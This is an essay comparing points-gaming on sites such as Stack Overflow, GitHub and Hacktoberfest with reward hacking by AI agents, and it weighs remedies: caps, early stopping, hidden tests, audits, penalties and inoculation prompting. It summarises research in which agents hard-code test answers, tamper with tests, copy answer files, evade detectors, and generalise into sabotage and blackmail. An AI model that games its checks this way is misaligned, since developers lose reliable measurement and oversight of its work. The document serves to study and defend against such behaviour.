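Stack Overflow users can earn at most 200 points a day from upvotes and suggested edits. Points above that don't carry over to the next day, according to the FAQ *How does reputation work*. Bounties and accepted answers don't count towards the limit.

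A vote ring can avoid a daily cap of 200 points by spreading its votes over several days. Suppose a ring gives one of its members thirty upvotes, worth 300 points. If they all arrive on one day, she gets only 200 points. If fifteen arrive on each of two days, she gets all 300. If the votes are spread over five answers, and the ring members who asked the questions accept all five, she gets another 75 points, which the cap doesn't apply to.

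The cap is better at slowing people down. A new user who relies on upvotes needs at least 15 days to reach the 3,000 points required to vote to close questions. According to one reply in *What is the reasoning behind the reputation cap*, a discussion among the site's users, this delay is the main benefit because it gives newcomers time to learn how the site works. The delay also gives moderators time to notice a voting ring.

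The cap takes the same 100 points from an honest user whose excellent answer gets thirty upvotes in a day, and that complaint started the discussion. Others said people stop posting once they reach the cap. One user had been tempted to hold back a promising post until midday so that its votes would fall on both sides of the midnight reset. None of them had measured whether the cap reduced gaming.

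Exemptions from a daily points limit give colluding users another way around it. The repair site iFixit also limits users to 200 points a day, but its co-founder, Wiens, wrote that it had built in an "escape hatch" for accepted answers, worth 30 points each, because they are so hard to earn. Users can earn these points much more easily by answering a friend's question.

A limit on each voter would hurt voting rings more and popular authors less, because a ring of six has to vote repeatedly to match thirty upvotes from thirty people on a popular answer. On daily.dev, a site for programmers, votes change someone's reputation only if the voter has at least 250 points, and each member can grant reputation only a limited number of times a day (daily.dev's *Reputation explained*). The obvious way for a ring to get around this rule is to recruit or buy additional established accounts.

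### Capped rewards

Developers can cap an agent's reward too. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of limiting the reward when training Google's small model Gemma2-2B against a reward model. With no limit, the reward kept rising while the answers got worse. By the end, the answers had more than doubled in length, and an AI judge that corrected for length preferred them to the untrained version's answers only 0.1 percent of the time.

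A fixed ceiling reduced the damage. The most successful method replaced the reward model's score $r$ with

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r-r_{\text{ref}})}}$$

where $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the score of an answer the model gave before this training. The new reward is the reward model's estimate of how likely people are to prefer the new answer to the old one. Going from 4 higher than the old score to 6 higher adds less than 0.02, so the agent gains very little from pushing the score to extremes. The judge preferred this model's answers 70.8 percent of the time.

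The ceiling on rewards has to stay fixed. Fu and colleagues also tried limiting rewards to within one standard deviation of their running average, and the judge never preferred the resulting answers. As the agent's scores rose, they raised the average and therefore the ceiling, like a daily cap on points that goes up whenever users reach it.

These results come mainly from one small model. The benefit was also smaller with GRPO, a training method that doesn't use a second network to predict rewards, so some of the improvement probably came from making that network's predictions more stable.

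A reward ceiling usually applies to each answer separately, so an agent can't get around it by saving answers for the next day. But the agent can still look for an easy way to reach the ceiling. For example, a coding agent that gets 1 for passing every test already has a capped reward, and it can earn the full reward by hard-coding the answers. Caps help when an exploit would otherwise score higher than honest work, as very long answers often do with a reward model, but not when both get full marks.

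### Stopping in time

Another way to limit how hard training pushes on a score is to stop early. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured what happens if developers don't. A large reward model stood in for human judgment, and smaller ones learned to imitate it. When the researchers picked the answer that a small model scored highest out of $n$ candidates, the true score, as the large model measured it, followed

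$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far behaviour has moved from where it started, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the small reward model. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.2, the true score peaks at 1.25 when $d$ is 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. Picking the best of 60,000 lowers the score to 1.16. Reinforcement learning followed a slightly different curve that also rose and fell. A penalty on the KL divergence, a common safeguard, had much the same effect on the true score as stopping early.

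The pattern seen in 2022, with models that are now old, still appears. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a model on medical questions using checklists of what a good answer should contain. The true score on a separate set of questions peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240, then averaged 28.2 percent over the last 200 of 600 steps, while the proxy score climbed to 72 percent. On science questions, the true score fell 22 points from its peak.

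Sometimes there is no good point at which to stop training. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal questions and tested it after 15, 30 and 45 steps of a 476-step run. Accuracy fell from 50 percent to 44 and then 33 percent, although the reward rose throughout. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under fairly general conditions, optimizing a proxy harder either moves the true score in only one direction or reverses its direction once. The legal model's accuracy seems to have been declining from the first test.

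More data allows more training before the scores diverge, but not much more. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\,K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and $K$ is the KL divergence allowed. Once $K$ exceeds $\log M$, a developer gains nothing by letting the agent move further. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40 percent. Their experiments fit this well, though they picked answers from a fixed model instead of training one, and again a reward model stood in for people.

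To stop training at the right time, developers need a measure that training isn't optimizing. Fu and colleagues suggest stopping when a capped reward levels off, which is convenient because developers already have that curve. But a reward can mislead while it is still rising. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a revised prompt that raised an AI judge's approval of a system's explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 percent by copying vocabulary the judge scored highly, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects.

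*EvalStop* (2026) instead ends training after a separate evaluation has declined several times in a row. In simulations, it wrongly stopped 1.5 percent of healthy runs. However, the simulated failures copied the 2022 curves, so they don't test other kinds of failure. A developer who keeps the best of twenty checkpoints is also selecting on the separate evaluation, so the chosen checkpoint's score will be partly due to luck.

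### Removing the counter

The best evidence about removing a measure comes from GitHub. On 19 May 2016, without warning, it removed two counters from users' profiles, one for their current streak of daily contributions and one for their longest. In *How Gamification Affects Software Developers*, Moldon, Strohmaier and Wachs (2020) reconstructed the streaks of 433,138 developers before and after the change. They included only developers whose location they could infer, because they needed to know when each person's day ended.

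| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of streaks over 14 days | nearly 26 days | 22 days |
| Share of streaks of at least 14 days that passed 100 days | 4.4% | 2.0% |
| Days with just one contribution, in streaks of at least 60 days | 36% | 32% |
| Weekend share of all contributions | 21.88% | 21.79% |
| Weekend share, developers with a streak of at least 20 days | 24.33% | 23.99% |

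The first two rows compare streaks that began in early 2016 with streaks that began in early 2017, and the others compare the years before and after the change. Very long streaks became less than half as common. Days with a single contribution also became less common, which suggests that some people had been doing the minimum to keep a streak going, though Moldon and colleagues didn't check the quality of those contributions.

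The effect on weekends is less certain. Moldon and colleagues also compared the weeks immediately before and after the change, and estimated that the weekend share fell by 9.9 percentage points using one week on each side, 3.7 using two and 2.4 using three. The estimate shrinks so quickly as the window widens that it probably depends heavily on what happened in particular weeks. When they repeated the two-week analysis with fake dates, none before the real change gave as large a drop, but some later in 2016 did. The yearly figures, which show a drop of a tenth to a third of a percentage point, are more reliable.

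Streaks also became less common among people who followed each other. Before the change, 38.6 percent of developers who had ever kept a streak of at least eight days had a connection who had also done so. A year later the figure was 26.5 percent, but it counts only streaks from the previous twelve months, so some of the drop comes from the shorter window.

Some developers carried on without the counter. Many who had joined public challenges to code for 100 days in a row gave up immediately. Others reached 100 days and then stopped, much like people who had just earned a badge. GitHub also kept its calendar, which shows each day's activity as a coloured square. People who wanted to look busy could still fill it in, and the software lets them put false dates on their work.

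Removing a measure works on people because it takes away their reason to pursue it, as closing Kirorank did at Amazon. An agent already trained on the measure can keep pursuing it without that reason, because removing the measure from its reward stops training from reinforcing the behaviour but doesn't necessarily undo it.

Khalifa and colleagues trained models to cheat on number puzzles, then gave them ordinary programming problems. All of the models cheated more than they had before the training, so the habit had spread well beyond the original grader. In the worst case, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, 41 percent of the solutions that passed the visible tests were confirmed cheats. The experiment didn't remove a reward halfway through training, but it suggests that a developer who finds an exploit should go back to an earlier version of the model or train against the exploit. Leaving out a bad measure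 from the start is easier, if there is something better to train on.

### Rewarding accepted work

Hacktoberfest, run by the cloud company DigitalOcean, gave T-shirts to people who submitted pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). At first, pull requests to any public project on GitHub counted, whether or not its maintainers wanted to take part.

According to *Overcoming spam during Hacktoberfest*, a 2020 YouTube video taught thousands of people to get a Hacktoberfest shirt by submitting meaningless changes. InfoQ's *Hacked Off Hacktoberfest* (2020) quotes a maintainer whose team had closed 11 spam pull requests on one project that day. Each one could notify the project's 485 watchers, for a total of more than 5,000 notifications.

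DigitalOcean changed the rules on 3 October so that a pull request counted only if the project had opted in or a maintainer had labelled the request as accepted (DigitalOcean's *Announcing Hacktoberfest 2020* (2020)). Spamming a project that had never asked to take part no longer earned anything. That should have reduced spam a lot, but there don't seem to be any public counts from before and after the change.

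The new rule relies on maintainers having a reason to reject bad work. Some participants had already avoided that check by creating fake projects and approving their friends' requests. Requiring projects to opt in doesn't prevent this, because the owner of a fake project can opt in too.

In AI training, the closest equivalent is to reward a finished result that passes a check instead of rewarding each action. This stops an agent from collecting points for useless intermediate steps. Bonuses that cancel out around a loop also do this. But coding agents already train on checked results, and they still tamper with tests and hard-code answers. In one case from *The Verification Horizon*, an agent working on Carbon, a date library, added a condition to its program because of how a visible test was set up. Other agents considered hidden tests, or how the grader would process their submission, when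 deciding what to submit.

METR's study of patches found that maintainers, who have to live with the code, are harder to satisfy than a test suite. But training can involve far more attempts than maintainers could read, so developers would need an AI model to do most of the reviewing. The agent could then learn to write patches that appeal to that model. The value of rewarding accepted work therefore depends on how good the reviewer is, whether the work comes from people or agents.

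### Changing what people see

Stack Overflow has also changed how it displays answers. It puts answers with equal scores in random order so that the first one posted doesn't stay on top by default. In 2021 it stopped pinning the accepted answer above the rest. Reddit lets moderators temporarily hide the scores of new comments.

Ordering answers randomly helps only while their scores are equal. If a short answer gets an upvote before a better one arrives, it is already ahead. Ending pinning stops an impatient asker from keeping a mediocre answer on top permanently, but it also gives votes more influence over the order, so people have more reason to form vote rings or downvote rivals.

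There is good evidence that visible scores influence voters. In 2013, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor reported an experiment on a news site in which they gave randomly chosen new comments a single upvote. Those comments' final scores were about 25 percent higher on average. Hiding scores should reduce this herding, but it is less clear how much any of these display changes has slowed the race to answer first.

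Users seem to prefer changing the order of answers to slowing people down. Stack Exchange's *Questions tagged [fastest-gun]* lists a proposal to make everyone wait 5 to 10 minutes before answering, which scored −26, and one to delay high-reputation users, which scored −39. A request to change the order of answers in contests scored 21.

All of these changes affect what voters see. The equivalent for an AI judge is to hide which answer came first or which model wrote it. Hidden tests, a more common remedy, instead withhold information from the agent being graded, much like an exam with unseen questions.

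### Hidden tests

Hidden tests are good at exposing programs that work only on the examples the agent could see. *SpecBench* (2026) gave coding agents a description of some software and visible tests that checked its features one at a time, then ran hidden tests that combined those features. Every leading agent did almost perfectly on the visible tests but worse on the hidden ones, and the gap was larger for smaller models. One agent wrote a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs in place of a compiler.

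A few hidden tests may not be enough to catch cheating, because agents often mix real code with shortcuts. *EvilGenie* (2025) holds back 30 percent of each problem's tests, up to ten. If a partly faked program has a 90 percent chance of passing each hidden test, independently of the others, it will pass all ten about 35 percent of the time. *EvilGenie* therefore treats even one hidden-test failure as suspicious if the program passed all the visible tests, and has people review these cases.

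The review is necessary because, as Khalifa and colleagues point out, passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones doesn't by itself prove reward hacking. A programmer might have forgotten about negative numbers. The distinction matters a lot to a researcher counting cases of reward hacking, though it may not matter to a developer who only wants working code, since the code is wrong either way.

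Hidden tests also become less useful if they determine the reward. The agent never sees them, but training still makes behavior that passes them more likely, so over many attempts the agent can adapt to their gaps. Developers can slow this by writing new tests regularly and keep a separate set that never affects training. Zhong and colleagues found that hiding tests also makes honest work harder.

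### Closing the loophole

The most direct remedy is to make a known exploit impossible. Foursquare tried to do this with a location check, but users could still get past it with false coordinates.

Thaman tested four protections in the Reward Hacking Benchmark, separately and then together. One removed files that the agent didn't need, such as the answer file that o3 had copied. Another used random file names or codes that the agent had to carry from one step to the next. A third moved the grader out of the agent's reach and made it reject badly formed results. The last checked that the agent had done each step.

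| Protection | Runs with an exploit |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Random names or codes | 5.2% |
| Checks on each step | 4.4% |
| Fewer accessible files | 4.1% |
| Protected grader | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

Each protection alone cut the exploit rate by less than half, because agents had several ways to cheat. All four together cut it by 88 percent, while the share of tasks that agents completed fell only from 83.2 to 82.8 percent. Most agents that lost a shortcut could therefore probably do the work honestly.

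Thaman modelled the unprotected version on common practice rather than making it artificially weak. SWE-bench also leaves test files where agents can read them. However, the count covers only exploits that fit Thaman's detection rules. It would miss any other exploits that agents switched to, so the true reduction could be smaller. Thaman expects the benefit to shrink as models find subtler exploits.

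These protections applied during testing, but they should be even more useful during training, because training can't reinforce an exploit that earns nothing. Foursquare had to keep stopping the same users from trying to cheat, but an agent that is never rewarded for reading an answer file is less likely to develop the habit.

### How well each remedy transfers

| Remedy | Evidence from platforms | Evidence from agents | Verdict |
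|---|---|---|---|
| Cap the reward or stop early | Caps delay vote rings, but nobody has measured how much they reduce gaming | Fixed ceilings and well-timed stopping preserved quality | Transfers when the exploit outscores honest work |
| Remove the measure | Very long GitHub streaks became less than half as common | Models trained to cheat on puzzles also cheated on other tasks | Works on agents mainly before training |
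| Reward accepted work | Hacktoberfest dropped rewards for unwanted requests, with no spam counts | Agents still cheat on checks of finished code | Transfers if the checker is hard to fool |
| Change what people see | Visible scores sway voters, but the effect on racing is uncertain | Hidden tests expose many shortcuts | Useful for both, by different means |
| Close the loophole | Foursquare stopped simple fakes but not false coordinates | Exploits fell from 6.5% to 0.8% of runs | Transfers well until someone finds another loophole |

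## Audits, penalties and appeals to honesty

A site can also leave its points system unchanged and test the people who game it, cancel what they gained, suspend them, or ask them to be honest. AI developers can do much the same with an agent. They can also tell an agent during training that it is allowed to cheat, though it would be strange for a site to tell its users this.

### Review audits

Stack Overflow asks users to review suggested edits, newcomers' posts and questions that someone wants to close. Some reviewers got into the habit of approving everything. To catch them, the company mixes in audits, tasks with a known right answer. Stack Exchange's *What is the purpose of this test?* explains that software picks the audits. The bad posts it uses have already been deleted as spam or as very poor, and the good ones have many upvotes and no downvotes. For suggested edits, a program inserts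 random words that may look useful at first glance but make no sense. The site hides the post's real score and author so that the audit isn't obvious.

An audit counts towards the reviewing badges only if the reviewer passes it. A single failure brings only a warning, but several in a short time can get her suspended from reviewing for days or longer.

Ignoring single failures makes sense because the audits are sometimes wrong. Suppose one review in 20 is an audit, half the audits use bad posts, and one audit in ten has the wrong answer on file. Over 100 reviews, someone who approves everything has about a 92 percent chance of failing at least one audit, but a careful reviewer still has a 39 percent chance. If the site waits for three failures, it flags 46 percent of the people who approve everything and only 1.4 percent of the careful reviewers.

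Audits can be wrong because other users' votes determine the expected answer. If careless visitors upvote an off-topic question, the software may classify it as good, and a reviewer who correctly votes to close it fails. Audits also disguise the post, so a reviewer who finds the original may mistake the audit for a copy and fail for reporting a duplicate.

Users have complained about these audits for years. In the most popular comment on Stack Exchange's explanation, a user asks for a button to say that an audit was flawed. Several people failed just because they opened the window for closing a question to see the reasons others had given. One gave up reviewing because he found the messages stupid and condescending. Another argued that audits reward people for agreeing with the crowd, when the point of having several reviewers is to get independent opinions. Stack Exchange replies that users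 can report a bad audit and that moderators can lift an undeserved suspension.

Some long-standing users think audits worked very well, and describe people who had approved everything, were suspended, and returned as good reviewers. This is only an impression, but the complaints about audits are also a biased sample, since few people write in about an audit they passed.

Developers can also plant audit items for agents, such as tests that no correct program can pass or the exploits that Roth and colleagues hid in text games. An agent that passes one kind of audit may fail another. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 never opened the hidden solution file but exploited buggy game code in 28 percent of runs. The Chinese model GLM-5.1 opened the solution file in 10 percent of runs and read its opponent's private instructions in 60 percent.

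Stack Exchange doesn't mind much if reviewers recognise an audit by investigating the post, because it wants them to investigate posts. An agent that recognises an audit is more of a problem, since it could behave well there and cheat elsewhere. Audits also give people a reason to be careful with every item, because any of them might be a test, but an agent has no such reason if its developers only record the result. Audits therefore work well for measuring cheating by agents, but they reduce it only if developers act on the results.

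### Cancelled votes and secret rules

Stack Overflow has tried to reverse the gains of vote rings almost since it opened. In December 2008 it began running a daily script that cancelled suspicious votes. In 2009 the company announced a stricter version in *More Voting Anomalies*. The new script deleted fake accounts used for voting and cancelled their votes, along with any other votes whose pattern was too far from the statistical norm. The company promised not to ban or penalise anybody, because it wanted to discourage the behaviour and not the user, but it now suspends some offenders.

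The announcement didn't explain how the checks worked, because the company didn't want users "optimizing around" them. If a site announced that it cancels votes when one person upvotes another five times in a day, members of a voting ring would limit themselves to four. But secrecy also affects honest users. Someone who upvotes a user she admires may have her votes reversed and be unable to find out what she did wrong. Secrecy probably also becomes less effective over time, since ring members can see which of their votes survive.

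For an agent, the equivalent of a secret rule is a hidden test that never affects training. Secrecy helps in both cases, but a site gradually reveals its rules by punishing people under them, while a developer can reserve a test for measurement.

### How large a penalty has to be

Cancelling votes looks like a weak deterrent, because a ring that gets caught ends up no worse off than if it had never tried. Take the ring of five that earns each member 40 points from one thread. Write $g$ for a member's gain, $p$ for the chance that the site catches the ring, and $F$ for any penalty on top of losing the gain. The member's average gain is

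$$(1-p)\,g-pF$$

so the ring stops paying when

$$F>\frac{(1-p)\,g}{p}$$

| Chance that the site catches the ring | Extra penalty at which a 40-point gain stops paying |
|---|---|
| 50% | 40 points |
| 25% | 120 points |
| 5% | 760 points |
| 1% | 3,960 points |

If the site only cancels the votes, as in 2009, cheating gains points on average unless the site catches every ring. However, cheating takes time. If a member could have earned 30 points honestly in the time the thread took, cancelling votes is enough to make cheating the worse choice once the site catches more than a quarter of rings, because the average gain then falls below three-quarters of 40, which is 30. The company relied on an argument like this in 2009, when it claimed that earning reputation legitimately would always be easier than gaming the system.

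The site can also cancel everything the ring has earned. If each thread carries a 5 percent risk of being caught, a member who has completed 19 threads undetected has 760 points to lose and would gain nothing, on average, from a twentieth. This penalty limits how many points a ring takes but doesn't stop people from forming one.

This calculation assumes the member has something to lose. A fine of 760 points means little to a new member with 15, and a suspension means little to someone who can open another account the same day.

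### Agents that can start again

Some AI agents, such as those on the ERC-8004 registries, already have reputations, but they can abandon a bad one cheaply. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that sells services and gets more business as its record improves. At any point it can keep working honestly, or take some of the money it is handling and start again with a damaged or empty record. It stays honest if the money it could take is less than the future profit it would lose plus the cost of starting again.

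Suppose a good record is worth $500 more in future profit than a new one, and a new identity costs $5. An agent that steals $600 it was handling and starts again under a new identity gains $95. A better record gives the agent more profit to lose but also larger sums to steal, so it doesn't necessarily prevent cheating. If the agent also had to forfeit a $100 deposit when it cheated, it would lose $5 by cheating. But honest agents have to provide the deposit too, and Gatta and colleagues find that this can affect how much effort they put into their work.

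The model applies to anyone who can easily trade under a new name, not only to AI agents. AI agents may differ in that no identifiable person has to be accountable for them. Suspension works poorly on such agents unless they have a deposit at stake or an owner who is liable for what they do.

### Penalties during training

Suspensions deter only people who know and care about them, but a penalty in training changes the agent directly. When a detector flags an attempted exploit, the training program lowers the reward for that attempt, whether or not the agent expected the penalty or has an identity to lose. The change also carries over to every copy of the trained model, whereas suspending one user doesn't change the others. But the agent has to try an exploit before a penalty can discourage it.

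The size of the penalty still matters. Khalifa and colleagues trained a model on number puzzles, giving it 1 for an honest solution and 0 for a failure. In separate runs, they reduced the reward for a cheat from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. A cheat always earned more than a failure, but a model that solves 40 percent of puzzles honestly earns 0.4 on average, so it would earn more by being honest than by cheating only if a cheat earned 0.25. Larger penalties suppressed cheating better in the experiment. They also helped on ordinary programming problems, where the share of passing solutions that were cheats fell from 38 percent to 15 percent.

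A file comparison could catch every cheat in these puzzles, because cheating always involved editing a file. A less reliable detector requires a larger penalty, as it does for a vote ring. If an agent solves 30 percent of problems honestly and a successful cheat earns 1, the penalty has to exceed 0.7 when the detector catches every cheat, and 1.4 when it catches half.

However, large penalties do more harm when the detector is wrong, because they teach the agent to avoid good work. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) compared two ways of penalising answers that showed signs of a shortcut. With no intervention, one small model ended up cheating 99.9 percent of the time and solved only 1.2 percent of the programming problems. Scaling down the training signal for suspected cheats worked better than subtracting a fixed amount. Scaling takes the most from answers with a high reward, which include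 the successful cheats, and hardly affects answers that earned almost nothing.

Penalising detected cheating can also teach a model to evade the detector, according to *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. Simple approaches left hacking rates of 70 to 100 percent in its medical chat and biography-writing tasks, but better-designed detectors greatly reduced them. In its coding task, adding easier training problems could also reduce cheating, which fits the evidence that agents cheat more when honest work is hard.

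Penalties are therefore more promising for agents in training than for website users, but only where developers have a good detector. Reward hacking is a problem largely because developers can't detect every cheat.

### Telling agents not to cheat

The easiest remedy is to ask the model not to cheat. Roth and colleagues gave five models three puzzle games with planted exploits. Some instructions contained only the rules of the game, some also told the agent to follow those rules, and some explicitly forbade hacking. All five models cheated less as the instructions became stricter, but cheating didn't stop even when it was forbidden.

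Some instructions also put agents under pressure, either by promising a reward for winning and punishment for losing or by saying that the agent would be replaced if it failed. This made little difference to how much agents cheated, and the Claude and Gemini models cheated less under more pressure. The threats were about losing, so the results don't show whether threatening to punish cheating would work. The nearest evidence is from Vaid's experiments, where agents were less likely to copy a cheat after learning that a teammate had been penalised, although most still copied it.

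Appeals to honesty have a mixed record with people too. In 2008, Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely reported that people cheated less on a puzzle task after trying to recall the Ten Commandments. Laboratories in several countries repeated the experiment for a report published in 2018 and found no such effect.

Instructions can be harmful if developers use them during training. Khalifa and colleagues compared several remedies on Qwen2.5-7B, the model that had cheated on 96 percent of the puzzles.

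| Remedy | Cheating | Puzzles solved honestly |
|---|---|---|
| Mild instruction not to edit the tests | Under 20% | Settled near 40% |
| Strict instruction not to edit the tests | Under 20% | Fell to zero |
| Telling the model to cheat in training, then dropping the instruction | Under 20% | Fell early, then partly recovered |
| Lower reward for cheating | Under 20% | Kept improving |
| Removing cheats from the examples it first learned from | Near zero | About 78% |

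The instructions stopped the cheating faster than the penalties did, but the model got much worse at the puzzles. Removing the cheats from the examples worked best. Each example needs checking only once, before training on rewards begins, but this can't help with exploits that a model discovers for itself. These results come from one small model on one kind of puzzle, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere. A clear rule is still worth including when people use an agent, because it reduces cheating and takes almost no effort to add, but developers shouldn't rely on it.

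### Telling agents that they may cheat

The third remedy in the table is inoculation prompting. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples of bad behaviour but changed the prompts to ask for it. For instance, if an example program worked only on the visible tests, the prompt would ask for a program like that. This is meant to teach the model to cheat when asked and behave normally otherwise. In four settings, models picked up less of the bad behaviour and still learned most of the useful skill. The prompts that made the model misbehave most before training worked best.

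Permission can also limit how far the effects of cheating spread. Training a model on one narrow kind of misconduct can make it misbehave in unrelated situations, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that had learned to reward hack on coding tasks also sabotaged safety research and cooperated with malicious users. When models were told in a training prompt that reward hacking was acceptable, they still hacked but didn't develop the wider misbehaviour. Companies that pay outsiders to find security flaws similarly distinguish authorised break-ins from crimes.

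Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found the same thing with Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. They trained it on 103 programming problems with faulty tests until it cheated almost every time. They then tested whether it would, for example, use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that monitors AI, or frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. Models trained with the prompt "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case" behaved about as well as models that had never learned to cheat, while models trained to cheat without the prompt behaved worse.

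Jose and Stastny also tried to give the model this belief beforehand, by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model then expressed approval of reward hacking, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had seen no such documents, with misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 compared with 0.25 to 0.36. A model's statements about cheating are evidently a poor guide to how learning to cheat will change it. Jose and Stastny tested only one model, however, and a developer could use far more documents.

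Golechha, Black and Bloom, of AISI, repeated Anthropic's experiment in 2026 with openly available models and did not find that permission helps. The prompt that asked for hacking produced the most misalignment on average. They say this result is hard to interpret because misalignment was rare on most of their tests and the margins of error were wide.

### Permission as a trigger

A model that has learned to misbehave only when a prompt permits it may also misbehave when it sees a similar prompt. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained models on material such as insecure code and obvious lies, with prompts that made the behaviour acceptable. The models did well on standard tests, but they misbehaved broadly when given the training prompt or harmless prompts with a similar form, even some with the opposite meaning. The problem was smaller when the models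 learned from their own answers or from examples that included reasoning, which is closer to how companies train models with rewards.

Other ways of cleaning up a model have the same weakness. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 20 percent insecure code and 80 percent harmless conversation. It gave misaligned answers to under 0.4 percent of ordinary questions, but to 22.3 percent when instructed to format its answers as code. Training on up to 10,000 harmless conversations after the insecure code didn't remove the problem either.

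Part of the apparent benefit of permission may come from using any fixed prompt in training and then removing it. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that even arbitrary prompts can tie what a model learns to the presence of the prompt, which can suppress good behaviour as well as bad once the prompt is removed. Rewording the prompt from one example to the next restored more of both.

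That doesn't explain the whole effect. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, prompts that asked for the bad behaviour protected better than placebo prompts, and strong versions reduced emergent misalignment from about 7 percent to 0.2 or 0.3 percent in three models. Some of the protection remained even when the prompt was present during testing.

*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) replaces the written permission with a trained label that nobody can produce by typing ordinary text. On programming problems, this removed the trigger in two of three models, but describing the cheat in words still brought it back in two of them. The method also failed on some tasks outside programming.

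Giving a model permission to exploit a faulty reward is worth trying when developers can't fix the reward, as long as they also test the model with prompts that resemble its training. The same approach wouldn't help on a website, because telling users that they may form vote rings would only lead to more vote rings.

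## How far the human record predicts what agents do

People have been gaming points on websites for nearly two decades, so developers might hope to learn from the record which exploits to expect from an agent. The argument for doing so has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Platforms and training programs both reward a proxy for what their designers want.
2. Gaming depends more on how the rewards work than on who receives them.
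3. Strategies that are common on platforms should therefore appear in agents wherever the rewards have the same structure.

Point systems and agent training both reward a proxy, but in different senses. Stack Overflow's points motivate a user only if she wants them or what they unlock, whereas a training reward changes an agent whether or not it wants anything. A score that an agent can see but isn't trained on may not reward it at all.

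### Rewarding one task out of two

Economics offers the best support for the claim that rewards matter more than character. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) modelled an employee who divides effort among several tasks. One of their aims was to explain why employers pay fixed wages even when they can measure output well and employees respond strongly to incentives.

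*Learning Under Moral Hazard with Instrumental Regression and Generalized Method of Moments* (2024) gives a compact version of the model. As in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, the employer sees only measurements of the worker's effort, but here effort has a private cost, and the employer sets in advance how much to pay for each unit measured. Much then depends on whether the tasks are substitutes, which *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) defines as tasks where more effort on one makes further effort on the other more costly.

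Suppose a volunteer on a question-and-answer site spends $x$ hours a week writing answers and $y$ hours checking them. The site can count her answers but can't tell how carefully she checked them, so it gives her a reward worth $w$ for each hour of writing and nothing for checking. She chooses $x$ and $y$ to maximise

$$wx+6(x+y)-\tfrac12(x^2+y^2)-\tfrac12xy$$

The second term is her enjoyment of the work. The squared terms make each further hour of a task more tiring than the last, and the final term makes each task more tiring the more she does of the other. Suppose also that the value to readers is $xy$, so answers she hasn't checked at all are worth nothing.

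| Reward per hour of writing | Hours writing | Hours checking | Value to readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

A small reward for writing answers helps readers, because the extra answers are worth more to them than the lost checking. Doubling the reward cancels the benefit, and doubling it again makes the site useless. If writing didn't make checking more tiring, the contributor would check for six hours whatever the reward, and a larger reward would only help readers.

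*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applies this lesson to AI. It may be better to reward the measurable task less strongly than possible, to protect the task that nobody can measure. A developer can easily reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but would find it hard to reward the car for making room for other drivers. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) uses the same theory to explain reward hacking, and argues that the theory fits AI unusually well because the structure of the performance measure is so transparent.

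The volunteer neglects checking without being dishonest, which supports the view that gaming comes from the rewards. But her tastes matter too. If her enjoyment of checking were 10 instead of 6, she would still check for more than five hours at the highest reward. The model therefore shows that rewards can produce gaming in ordinary people, but not that the rewards matter more than who receives them.

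### Differences between people and trained agents

An agent faces a trade-off like the volunteer's, even though it doesn't get tired. It can use only one approach per attempt, so if training makes an exploit more probable, honest work becomes less probable. The agent doesn't enjoy checking, but it starts with habits from earlier training. A KL divergence penalty, which keeps the agent close to its starting behaviour, protects those habits somewhat as enjoyment protects the volunteer's checking.

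People also vary much more than copies of a model do, so an average over many people is a poor guide to any one model. Only about a fifth of the users who earned one Stack Overflow badge steered strongly towards it. If one user in five games a badge, about 200 out of 1,000 will, and rarely fewer than 175 or more than 225. But if one model in five learns an exploit and a developer runs 1,000 copies of a single model, either almost all of the copies will use the exploit or almost none will. Khalifa and colleagues found a split close to this with number puzzles, where one model ended up cheating on almost all of them and another on hardly any.

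People and agents also find exploits differently. A person can read the rules, think of a vote ring and start one the same day. Training can reinforce an exploit without any plan or intention to cheat, but only after the agent has tried it. If an agent tries a particular exploit once in a million attempts, the exploit has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in 100,000 attempts. Agents may therefore miss strategies that take several coordinated steps, even when those strategies would earn more reward. Language models are closer to people in this respect, because they can reason about how a grader works.

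Many people think of an exploit and decide against it. METR's professional testers hardly ever hacked its tasks the way models do, even though they had money at stake. But training reinforces any exploit that scores well unless developers build in some restraint.

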